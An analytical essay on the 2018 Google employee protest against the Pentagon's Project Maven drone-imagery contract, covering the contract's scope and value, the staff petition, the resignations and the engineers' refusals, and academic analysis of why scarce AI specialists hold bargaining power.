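# Project Maven and Employee Refusal as a Means of Restraining AI

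## What Project Maven was and why Google's staff objected

Project Maven is a programme that the US Department of Defense began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military imagery, starting with drone video. Google became a supplier that September without announcing it. When its employees found out early in 2018, thousands of them protested and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would let the contract lapse, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares the episode with a new staff protest against a Pentagon deal eight years later.

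The protest relied on employee refusal, in which staff try to change what their employer builds or sells by refusing, or threatening to refuse, to do particular work. How far this can restrain AI depends a good deal on what the staff know, when they know it, and what the company stands to lose. In Google's case, these factors depended on what the Pentagon was buying.

### Drone video and object detection

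Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the new team the job of turning the department's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence "at speed", starting with video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in support of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Work asked for software that would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, and he wanted it integrated into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The team was then to move on to other areas of defence intelligence.

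The department had far more video than people to watch it. According to Allen (2017), a think-tank analyst who wrote an early account of the programme, a single drone of the relevant types produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of it. Nobody ever looked at most of the footage. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said that hiring 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Trajectory Magazine's report on his keynote speech at an intelligence conference.

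An object detector is a neural network that engineers train on images in which people have marked and named the objects of interest. In each new frame of video, it marks the position of every object it detects and gives it a label such as "truck" or "person". Labelling the training images is slow manual work. Allen reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets and that the team hoped for a million by the end of January 2018, because the software had to cope with different altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions. The team's immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of object. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team day to day, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before.

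The software was several steps removed from an air strike. It marked objects in the video, an analyst judged whether they mattered, and the analyst's findings became part of the intelligence that commanders used. The Intercept, an investigative news site, described the system as essentially a recommendation tool for analysts. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon". Early press coverage made the same point, and Breaking Defense (2017) told readers that the AI did not control weapons launches. The Pentagon had chosen drone video partly because of this distance from strikes. Allen wrote that outside experts had advised it to find a narrow, data-rich problem in which human lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster.

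Still, human review of this kind covers only what the software flags. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, but an object the software misses will go unnoticed unless someone happens to be watching the raw video, and an analyst with three times the footage will watch less of it. The military can also use the video for more than counting objects. Allen pointed out that drone surveillance can help it decide whether a person is directly taking part in hostilities, which may make that person a lawful target. A human did stand between the detection and the strike, but the detection could still contribute to the strike, and the 2018 dispute over Maven was about how much that contribution mattered.

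Analysts supporting real drone missions against ISIS received Project Maven's first algorithms in early December 2017. These may not have included Google's code, because an internal Google timeline that surfaced later showed that Air Force analysts were to begin testing the company's work in June 2018. It is hard to establish who built the December version because the Pentagon refused to name Maven's contractors.

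### The contract and its price

Google signed an 18-month Project Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia, rather than directly with the Pentagon. This arrangement kept Google's name out of public view. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later reminded her staff that the contract would end in March 2019, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

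The contract's value was also disputed. At a company meeting after the news broke, Greene put it at "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), published at the end of May, reported higher figures in emails from September 2017. In them, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. She added that, as the programme grew, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

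The Intercept read the $250 million a year as Google's expected revenue, and most retellings repeat this, but Black did not write whose spending she meant or who would receive it. By Allen's account, Maven had cost about $70 million by the end of 2017, and the Pentagon added another $100 million in the spring of 2018, so $250 million a year seems at least as likely to be a forecast for the whole programme as for one supplier's share. The gap between $9 million and $15 million is smaller but harder to explain, because Black was describing a deal the company had just made.

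Google's managers hoped to gain more from Maven than either figure. Black called the project "directly related" to a memo of hers on the Defense Department's move to cloud computing. The Intercept took this as a reference to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Black also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". Greene was trying to break into government cloud sales, a market dominated by Microsoft and Amazon, which had also competed for Maven. The contract offered her division a certificate and a reputation as well as revenue. Dropping it would therefore cost Google more than $9 million or $15 million, though nobody outside the company could have said how much more.

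Google's executives also discussed how to handle publicity, and they disagreed. ECS and Google had agreed that neither would issue a press release without the other's consent, and Black wrote that the Defense Department would not mention Google without its approval. She still wanted to announce the deal. Reporters could request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and she expected the news to "eventually get out", so she argued that Google should release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, wrote, "This is red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google." She particularly feared a story that Google was secretly building AI weapons, which would spoil the image of "humanistic AI" that she and Greene had been promoting. The group had no press plan and agreed that it should shape the story quickly, but Google announced nothing.

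Li's fear came true, and secrecy had made the story worse. Black was right that the news would get out, though it came out by a route she had not mentioned.

### How staff found out

In the last days of February 2018, about five months into the contract, someone shared information about the project on an internal Google mailing list. Discussion spread through the company within the week. Some people who had joined the discussion or knew of it then talked to reporters without permission. On 6 March, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo, and The Intercept published its account of the ECS arrangement the same day. Google immediately confirmed its role to Gizmodo and Fortune. Vanian's (2018) *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* reported the confirmation in Fortune that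 evening.

Google's staff learned about Maven from colleagues, on an internal channel that many employees could read, and the press reported on it about a week later because some of them talked. The team on the project was small by Google's standards (Shanahan had met 50 of its members in October 2017), and the mailing list spread the news to people who had never heard of ECS Federal. Google seems to have recognised the role of such lists, since Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company later shut down many of them. According to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme, the government also exempted Maven from Freedom of Information requests not long after the Google controversy.

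### The objection and the defence

In those first weeks, employees objected for different reasons. According to Conger and Cameron's sources, some were outraged that Google would lend its resources to surveillance technology for drone operations, while others thought the project raised ethical questions about machine learning that the company should have faced. The objection that came to dominate was about complicity, and employees could raise it without believing that Google was building a weapon. They reasoned that drone video helps the military choose whom to attack and that Google was making that video easier to analyze, so its engineers would share responsibility for the deaths that followed, even if a soldier made every decision.

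Google answered that its part was limited and harmless. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the pilot supplied open-source TensorFlow tools for recognising objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". TensorFlow is a machine-learning library that Google gives away, so the statement implied that the Pentagon was getting little it could not have downloaded. The spokesperson acknowledged that military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns" and promised safeguards. Greene told employees that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons. *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, June 2018) called the work "low-res object identification" and gave saving lives as its "overarching intent".

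The open-source argument is the weakest part of Google's defense. Anyone could download TensorFlow, but the Pentagon was paying millions of dollars for people who could make it work on drone footage. The internal timeline shows Google's staff doing that work. They visited Beale Air Force Base in California in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers kept improving it and its user interface with the military. The team was also considering "more challenging use-cases" beyond detection, classification and limited tracking. According to Quartz, emails that Gizmodo obtained describe managers' pitch for a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building and see everything associated with it, and would monitor vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city in close to real time. The pitch doesn't prove that Google built such a tool, but it makes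 it hard to describe the company as a passive supplier of free software.

The claim that the use was non-offensive has more support. Cukor's public statements back it, as does the advice the Pentagon followed in choosing the project, and no evidence has emerged that Google's code selected anyone for attack. In a 2026 opinion piece, which SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter* summarises, Greene went further and called the protest a misunderstanding. She wrote that the footage was not real-time, that the uses included landmine detection and disaster recovery, and that the contract expressly excluded offensive targeting, which the programme took on only under later contractors. Her account deserves some caution because she is defending her own decision and did not mention landmines or disaster relief in her 2018 post. Work's founding memorandum also gave the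 project's purpose as the campaign against ISIS.

Even if Greene is right on every point, the staff's objection stands, because it concerned what the military would do with the software's output, and she had conceded in 2018 that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". Staff made the same point in their April 2018 letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, whose text appears in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They wrote that once Google had delivered the technology, the military could "easily" use it to assist in flying drones or launching weapons. Both sides could agree on what the software did and still disagree about whether a supplier is responsible only for what its product does on delivery or also for what a customer can foreseeably do with it later. On that question, the programme's later history, which Greene cites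 in Google's defence, supports the staff at least as much as it supports Google.

### Four forms of pressure

Pulse Nigeria, a news site, reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project, others refused to work on it or leaked documents to reporters, and about a dozen resigned. These four forms of pressure recur in every later case.

A petition is a joint written demand to management. Signing requires little sacrifice, so managers can learn from a long list of names how widely staff share an objection, but much less about what the signatories would give up for it. Withholding work means staying in the job but declining a particular task, and it hurts the employer to the extent that nobody else can readily take the task over. Resignation withdraws all of a person's work for good, which makes it the most convincing signal, but each employee can send it only once.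 Disclosure means passing information about the work to people the employer did not intend to have it, whether colleagues, the press, a regulator or the public. At Google, disclosure came first, as it had to, because employees could not refuse a project they had not heard of.

The economist Albert Hirschman divided the ways people respond to an organisation they object to into exit (leaving) and voice (staying and pressing for change). Resignation is exit and a petition is voice. Withholding work and disclosure are also forms of voice, but they are more damaging to the employer, since one deprives it of labour and the other takes the dispute outside the organisation. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could easily leave, but each person who does leave is one fewer to complain from inside.

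## How the 2018 protest ended Google's contract

Most of Google's staff first heard of Project Maven in late February 2018, but a few had known since the autumn and had already tried to stop it. An organiser of the later campaign, using the pseudonym Kim, told the tech worker and writer Ben Tarnoff that dissent began around September 2017, when Google signed the contract. By January, at least a dozen teams knew about the project. People from the cloud division, the AI research groups and the communications staff took their objections to Diane Greene and to official channels. According to Kim, human resources and the ethics compliance staff dismissed their objections.

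Laura Nolan, the engineer who later resigned over Maven, was then a technical lead in Dublin. She told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that, at a meeting in late 2017, a colleague warned her that her team would have to help build data centres for classified information. When she asked why Google would take on anything so complex and expensive, he answered that it was for Project Maven. She then raised her objections with "pretty much every senior person I could". Other colleagues did not believe her.

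*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, also reports that several senior engineers objected before most of the company knew about the project. So for about five months managers heard complaints from people whose work they valued, and the project continued. This was voice in Hirschman's sense, but managers could reject it without anyone else finding out.

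### The letter to Sundar Pichai

The objectors then described the project and their concerns on Google's internal social network. Accounts differ on who wrote the post that spread the news. One on the AI Now Institute's website credits Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer with a long record of challenging management, while Kim credits a group. Greene replied to the post, insisting that Maven was for strictly non-offensive purposes, and many employees contradicted her in the comments.

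Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, called the discovery "a watershed moment". She thought Google would have crossed a significant line if it had been able to join a drone programme without any dissent from its staff. On that view, a protest was worthwhile even if the contract survived, because managers would at least expect opposition the next time.

The response to the post encouraged the people who wrote it to write to chief executive Sundar Pichai. Laura Nolan credits Whittaker with writing the letter, while Kim describes it as the work of several people. It began with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war" and demanded that Google cancel Project Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The wording appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over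 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The signatories also rejected in advance the excuse that Google merely supplied a part, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". The Software Ethics Casebook reprints this passage.

Meeting the letter's demand to cancel Maven meant giving up one modest contract and whatever goodwill came with it. Its other demand, a permanent ban on "warfare technology", would have limited what Google could sell to the largest buyer in the federal government. The letter did not define the term. An image detector for drones would probably fall under it, but it is much less clear whether cloud storage for an army's payroll would. The letter left Google to draft the policy, so Google would have to decide such cases.

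By Kim's account, the letter gained about a hundred signatures on its first evening and a thousand within 24 hours. The next day, Greene made a special announcement at TGIF, Google's weekly all-hands meeting, to answer the criticism. During questions afterward, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had beyond this session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question was itself a voice and that very few companies would allow it. Kowitt, who dates the meeting to March 2018, reports the same exchange.

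Kim conceded that Brin was right about other companies, but said almost everyone who heard the remark found it out of touch. Another five or six hundred people signed that day and a thousand more the next. If Kim's memory is accurate, some 2,500 people had signed within about three days, and most of the letter's early support came before anyone outside Google had read it. Someone then leaked it to the New York Times. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on 4 April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers.

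Later reports give higher totals, mostly because the reporters counted later. Gizmodo (2018) put the number at nearly 4,000 in May, Bloomberg had it above 4,000 by the start of June, and both Kowitt and Tarnoff give a final figure of nearly 5,000. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's headline gives "over 4000" with the date 4 April, which conflicts with the New York Times count from the same day, so the Centre probably took the number from a later report. Four thousand people were roughly 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff, a small minority but a very large number to sign a complaint to their own chief executive.

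### Greene's assurances and the meetings

Management responded mainly by holding more meetings. A couple of weeks after the TGIF session, it invited everyone in the company to three two-hour discussions of Maven, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Employees talked in small groups for the first hour and questioned executives in the second. Kim recalled a woman with thirteen years at Google telling the executives that, for the first time, she did not trust them.

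Kim also said that managers hoped some employees would defend the project and that nobody did. But an attendee told Gizmodo that the sessions included speakers on both sides, and Laura Nolan remembers that some employees supported the work. People who attend a two-hour meeting about a controversial contract are also more likely than their colleagues to be angry about it. Still, the meetings let critics in Dublin or Tokyo hear how many others agreed with them. Kim thought the company's international workforce was "absolutely critical", since many supporters of the protest came from places where the American military had done great damage. Kowitt likewise reports that the argument about supporting "our" military did not always persuade employees outside the United States.

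Greene made her first concession at one of these gatherings. Fortune (2018), citing the trade publication Defense One, reported on 13 April that she had told a town hall that week that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no further work on Maven or anything like it until they were ready. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without such guidelines. Employees could fairly ask why the lack of principles was a reason not to sign a second contract but not a reason to suspend the first. According to Kim, executives answered that they could not put the business on hold while they worked out where the ethical line was.

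Meanwhile, some of what Greene had told staff turned out to be wrong. She had said the contract was worth $9 million, well below the figures in internal emails. Kim said leadership had also described Maven as a one-off, until Defense One reported on 12 April that it was a pilot for further collaboration and part of Google's push for the JEDI cloud contract. Kim called these statements lies and thought exposing them hurt management as much as anything else the campaign did.

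Greene explained herself on 8 June in a note to staff that Bloomberg saw. "I did not always have accurate information," she wrote, giving the contract's value as an example. She regretted not correcting the figure sooner, but said that "in the current climate of leaks" a correction would also have leaked and set off another round of press coverage. By her account, she had not set out to deceive anyone about the price, but she let the figure stand after learning it was wrong. Staff who later found out had one more reason to believe reporters over their managers.

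Between meetings, small groups of employees kept up the protest, mostly without central direction. One group submitted a Maven question to every TGIF and got colleagues to vote it up the list so that executives had to answer it. Others logged press coverage, compiled a timeline of the dealings with the Pentagon, collected personal statements and kept a list of people who had quit. Employees also made stickers and a profile picture for the internal social network. One group posted jokes about Maven every day on Memegen, Google's internal meme generator, and according to Kim the leadership began to use those memes to gauge how much employees were talking about the project. Everyone who signed the letter joined an announcement list, which put them in touch with whichever of these efforts they wanted to help.

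### The air-gap refusal

A much smaller protest had begun earlier in the year. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported on 21 June that a group of influential engineers in the cloud division had declined to build a security feature called an air gap. Admiring colleagues called them the Group of Nine. Four current and former employees described the episode, but none would name the engineers.

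An air gap physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network. Commercial clouds normally store many customers' data on shared hardware, but an agency behind an air gap has its own equipment. Experts disagree about how much security this adds. Jim Reavis, who runs the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, thought part of the appeal was psychological. But air gaps were a critical part of the separate government clouds that Amazon and Microsoft had already built. Those clouds brought both companies "High" federal certificates, which allowed them to hold sensitive or classified data. Google had only the "Moderate" certificate. Bloomberg reported that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap and similar measures.

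Google lost no output as long as the 4,000 employees who signed the letter kept writing code. But it needed an air gap to complete its government cloud, the cloud to get the certificate, and the certificate to sell to the most secretive agencies. When the engineers responsible for the air gap stopped work, they held up every later step, including the work of salespeople and bid writers who had no objection to the Pentagon.

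Bloomberg judged that the air gap was not technically very difficult and that Google could easily have found other engineers to replace the nine. Laura Nolan's memory of a "very complex and expensive" undertaking seems to point the other way, though she was describing whole data centres and Bloomberg a single feature. Instead of reassigning the work, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the group out and said that the feature would be postponed, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope. Hölzle's reasons can only be inferred. He would have had to ask other engineers to take over something that respected colleagues had publicly refused on principle, and each further refusal would have made the next one easier. He had also faced a similar protest after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, when several engineers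 threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped with government surveillance. A former executive who was in the room said that Hölzle supported them.

Bloomberg's sources believed that the boycott set off the larger protests and ultimately forced executives to give up Maven. The claim is hard to test because the sources were employees describing colleagues whom many at the company had come to admire, and the article dates the refusal only to "earlier this year". The direct effect was limited, since the nine withheld work that Google wanted for future military contracts, and the article does not suggest that this slowed the drone software. By late June it was unclear whether Google had dropped the air gap or still meant to build it. The nine more likely contributed to the end of Google's work on Maven by showing other employees, and management, that some staff would do more than sign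 a letter. Pichai later told a New York Times conference that "we don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people actually building AI.

### The resignations

In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. The Intercept later reported "nearly a dozen", and Tarnoff wrote "dozens" in the introduction to his interview with Kim. The smaller figure has better support, since Gizmodo spoke to several of the people leaving and had sources who described a document in which many of them explained their reasons. Tarnoff's larger number may include people who left later or for several reasons.

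The employees who resigned had concerns beyond drones. Some believed that humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others feared that users would stop trusting the company. Many said that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen, and some mentioned Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and its handling of diversity. One concluded, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined in 2011 and left in April, told Bloomberg that the company had not been clear about the contract or how the Pentagon was using its software. He said managers had seemed surprised that anyone minded.

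Many of the employees who resigned wrote about why, and colleagues collected their accounts in a document that circulated inside the company, so resigning also became a way to voice their objections. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," one of them told Gizmodo.

Some of the protesters called themselves the Maven Conscientious Objectors, after people who refuse military service on grounds of conscience. The name fits the employees who quit and the Group of Nine better than it fits the whole campaign, because most people who signed the letter had no Maven work to refuse. Whittaker told Kowitt that tech workers were beginning to say, "I don't want to be complicit in this". She also said she saw few other structures checking the power of technology companies.

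Laura Nolan left Google after the dozen who resigned in May. Girl Geek X, a site for women in technology, dates her departure to June, when the contract's end was already settled. She had learned about Maven earlier than most, but she told the Internet Health Report that the last straw was the new AI Principles, which still allowed a broad range of surveillance work. She also said she expected to be able to speak more freely outside the company.

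### The academics' letter

The protest also drew support from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of employees across the industry, started a petition calling on Google to abandon Maven and on other large companies, including Amazon and IBM, to refuse Pentagon work. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic campaign against autonomous weapons, published an open letter supporting the staff. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, wrote it with Lilly Irani, a professor who had once worked at Google.

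ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* addressed Pichai, Greene, Fei-Fei Li and Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran its parent company, Alphabet. It backed the staff's demand that Google end the contract and called for an international treaty against autonomous weapons. It also asked Google and Alphabet to commit not to develop military technologies or put the personal data they collect to military use. More than 90 academics had signed when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Intercept counted over 700 by 1 June, and the Software Ethics Casebook puts the eventual number above a thousand.

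The academics added two arguments to the staff's own. First, Google holds personal data on people all over the world, and the academics argued that using it for one country's military would betray the trust on which the business depends. There is no sign that Maven used such data, so this was a warning about where the relationship might lead. Second, they argued that by helping with Maven, Google would bring the world closer to "authorizing autonomous drones to kill automatically". Business Insider asked at the time whether that was true, given Google's insistence that its work was not offensive. The claim goes too far as a description of Maven in 2018, when analysts reviewed what the software flagged, but it is more defensible as a forecast. A drone would need software that reliably recognises people and vehicles to attack them without a human, and developing such software for another purpose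 still makes that step easier.

Kim thought the letter had "a massive effect", mainly because of who had signed it. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, had been Page's doctoral adviser. Li was a Stanford professor and ran its AI lab, so the letter was a judgement from people in her own profession. Managers could more easily believe that a web developer or a recruiter had misunderstood the technology than that prominent computer scientists had, some of whom had trained Google's founders and might be training its next recruits. Kim didn't have access to the executives' discussions, though, so the belief that the letter put "a ton of pressure" on Li is an organiser's guess.

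### What Google conceded on 1 June

Gizmodo, reporting on the resignations, concluded that the pressure had done little to sway Google, and Kim remembered that some organisers were becoming demoralised. On the morning of Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division's weekly meeting, known as Weather Report, that Google would not seek a follow-up contract for Maven.

Three people told Gizmodo what Greene said, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the passage. She said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had made the original decision when it was going after military work more aggressively. New principles on the use of AI would follow the next week. By this account, she cited the damage to Google's reputation and did not say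 that the work was wrong. A company that gives up a contract for that reason could take up similar work again once the publicity was less damaging.

That afternoon one of the organisers emailed the more than 4,000 signatories. The message began "Today was big" and said Greene had also promised that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts", according to The Star (2018), a Malaysian newspaper that carried Bloomberg's report. The Intercept reported the same day, citing several people with knowledge of the announcement, that Google had not committed to forgoing other military contracts involving AI. Both reports could be accurate if Greene ruled out only work closely resembling Maven, since a contract for military logistics software, for example, is not obviously "similar" to a drone-video contract. The employees who celebrated may have heard a wider promise than she made. Google was still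 bidding for other Defense Department cloud contracts three weeks later.

The concession also fell short of the letter's demand that Google cancel the Maven contract. Google instead let it expire in March 2019, according to Fortune and The Intercept, though Gizmodo's sources gave only the year. Google's engineers could therefore keep improving the software for another nine months, about half the life of the contract. Kim asked Google to cancel the contract immediately and admit that the project had been a mistake, but Google did neither.

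In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed at the end of the term that the company was not renewing the contract. He added that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Google had worked with the Defense Department on the handover.

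## Why scarce staff have bargaining power

The Google employees who protested against Maven had no union, and most of them kept working, yet the company let the contract lapse. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes successes like this to a shared culture among people who work on AI and a shortage of such people. It uses a definition of bargaining power from the study of trade unions, in which a party has power to the extent that it can impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing its own. An engineer who could find a similar job within a month risks little by quarrelling with her employer, while the employer may need most of a year to replace her.

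### Five factors in a dispute

Earlier work on unions identified five economic factors that affect how well workers do against management: the product, the structure of bargaining, the technology of production, the labour market and the workers' commitment to act together. Belfield applied each to AI staff.

A manufacturer can build up stock before a strike and sell it while the factory stands idle, but an online service needs continual maintenance, so Belfield thought technology companies were less able to outlast a dispute. He added that companies selling to the public have more to fear from bad publicity, and he contrasted Google with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, doubt the point about maintenance, noting that a company suffers no immediate, acute harm when software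 engineers stop fixing bugs or adding features. If they are right, an engineers' strike would hurt a technology company slowly, and the greater danger is that engineers leave for good.

The technology of production affects staff bargaining power because it determines how many people can do the job. Belfield argued that companies doing AI research could not keep operating with only a few staff and would struggle to find replacements, though this might change if they moved from research to more routine work. As evidence that demand for specialists exceeded supply, he cited a 2018 New York Times report that people with little or no industry experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. The size of the supply was uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 22,400 people to 300,000, presumably because they defined specialists differently.

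On commitment, Belfield cited a small survey of British technology workers in which 16 per cent of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. Threats to leave are easier to believe from a group whose members have left before.

Only the structure of bargaining favoured employers. Technology companies have few unions, so staff must organise from scratch for each dispute, and non-disclosure agreements can keep them from speaking publicly even after they leave. High pay partly offsets these disadvantages, since well-paid staff can live on their savings for a while.

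### Staff as experts and as a veto player

Scarcity explains why managers fear losing AI staff, but not why managers or governments would listen to staff about the ethics of weapons. Belfield explained this with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field, standards for judging claims, and a policy aim. One such community, made up of nuclear scientists and strategists, played a key role in the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. These experts tend to be more persuasive when the issue is new and prominent, they can reach decision-makers, there is good data, their aims fit existing institutions, they step in early, and they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers had largely met these conditions.

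He described a mixed record. Researchers helped to get lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision, onto the agenda of United Nations talks, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about them, but they did not get a ban. They had more success in April 2018, when 50 academics said they would boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) over a research centre it had set up with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The 50 academics did not need to be employees, because they were threatening to withhold their collaboration.

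In an appendix, Belfield described employees as a veto player, political scientists' term for anyone who must agree to a change before it can happen. The American government and the managers of several AI organisations wanted to work together on military AI. He suspected that they had seen this as a matter between the two of them, but employees turned out to be a third party. In this theory, a status quo is harder to change when the parties want very different things and each is internally united. The status quo in 2020 was that few prominent American AI organisations did research on lethal autonomous weapons.

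Google's staff had no legal power to block the company's work on Maven, so "veto" overstates what happened there. Their refusal could work as a veto only if managers could not find enough willing people inside the company or hire them from outside. It also constrained only Google, and the Pentagon was free to look for another supplier, as it did for Maven.

Several of Belfield's forecasts have held up. He expected universities to train more AI specialists but thought demand might keep pace, and at the top of the market demand has outgrown supply. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Belfield also expected staff to lose influence as the terms of debate became fixed, and within two years Boag and colleagues reported that companies had learned to wait out open letters. He suggested that the Pentagon's ethics principles,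 then in draft, might bring Silicon Valley and the military closer together. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) records that the department adopted five principles in February 2020.

Belfield's expectation that employees would broadly keep their veto has fared worse. Leading AI companies now supply the Pentagon, and by 2026 Google's staff were protesting against a new deal with it. His factors also do not fit every AI company equally well. Anthropic, founded in 2021, sells mainly to businesses, so it depends less on the public's goodwill than Google does. Belfield did not consider that AI might take over some of the specialists' work, which would make them easier to replace.

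### What it costs to lose specialists

A rough calculation shows how bargaining power depends on the size of a contract. Suppose that a company keeps 20 per cent of a contract's value as profit, and that replacing one specialist costs $1 million in recruiters' fees, a signing bonus and work left undone. Both figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. If *n* people leave because of a contract worth *V*, the company loses money on it when

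*n* × $1 million > 0.2 × *V*

Greene put Maven's value at $9 million. The profit on that would be $1.8 million, less than the cost of losing two employees. A $250 million contract would bring in a profit of $50 million, so the company would lose money if more than fifty employees left.

Google lost about a dozen people over Maven, which on these assumptions cost it $12 million. That is more than six times the profit on a $9 million contract and four times the profit on the $15 million mentioned in Aileen Black's emails. However, dropping the contract would not bring those people back, so a manager deciding in late May 2018 should have treated the resignations mainly as evidence of how many more people would leave if the work continued.

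The company may also lose recruits and sales. Suppose that 20 people it wanted to hire go elsewhere because of the controversy, and that finding and paying a substitute costs an extra $200,000 each time. The total is $4 million, more than twice the profit on the $9 million contract, even if no one resigns. Suppose also that the company has annual sales of $100 billion, roughly those of Google's parent at the time, and loses one ten-thousandth of them. At the same margin, it forgoes another $2 million in profit. Together these losses are more than three times the profit on the small contract, but they only reduce the number of departures needed to make the large one unprofitable from fifty to forty-four. Recruits and customers react more to the controversy than to the price of the contract, so these losses are about the same in both cases.

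The example leaves out the main reason Google wanted Maven, which was its hope of winning the $10 billion JEDI contract. If the work on Maven had raised Google's chance of winning JEDI by five percentage points, it would have been worth another $100 million in expected profit, and the company could have lost a hundred specialists before the losses outweighed the gain. Conceding also teaches staff that protest works, so they may try it again, and some employees may leave because the company turned the military away.

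The example also treats all specialists as having equal leverage, although the nine air-gap engineers had far more than most. It counts only the employer's costs and ignores the pay and shares that people who resign may give up. Each employee also knows that one resignation is unlikely to change the outcome, so twenty people may all stay even though each would leave if sure that the others would too.

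### Twenty-five disputes

Most disputes begin well before anyone resigns. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) divides the process into three steps. First, someone identifies a harm, defined as an effect that can arise even when the technology works as designed. Management then decides whether any existing rule covers it and what to do, sometimes with advice from in-house ethics specialists. The third step is the response. If everyone accepts the decision, staff may change the product or relabel its data. Otherwise, some may turn to whistleblowing or collective action.

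Maven went through all three steps, though managers had no written AI principles for judging the early complaints. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that the second step is difficult for managers because recognising a harm can threaten a profitable product. Managers may still act if they think damage to the company's reputation will cost more.

The paper also classifies the grounds on which workers claim a say. Delivery riders and drivers whose work an algorithm controls can say they suffer the harm themselves. Engineers can claim a right to decide how others use what they have made, as Google's engineers did over Maven. Workers can also point to what they know from building a system. In 1986, a group that included fourteen AT&T employees told President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would be too error-prone to rely on.

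To build the model, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected 25 collective actions involving AI from 2010 to 2020, ten of them protests against specific corporate contracts. They describe the set as drawn from the US AI industry, though it includes strikes by Chinese food couriers, the KAIST boycott and a lawsuit by British Uber drivers in a Dutch court. They searched English-language news archives, so they could not include complaints that companies settled quietly. That probably makes internal channels look less effective than they are.

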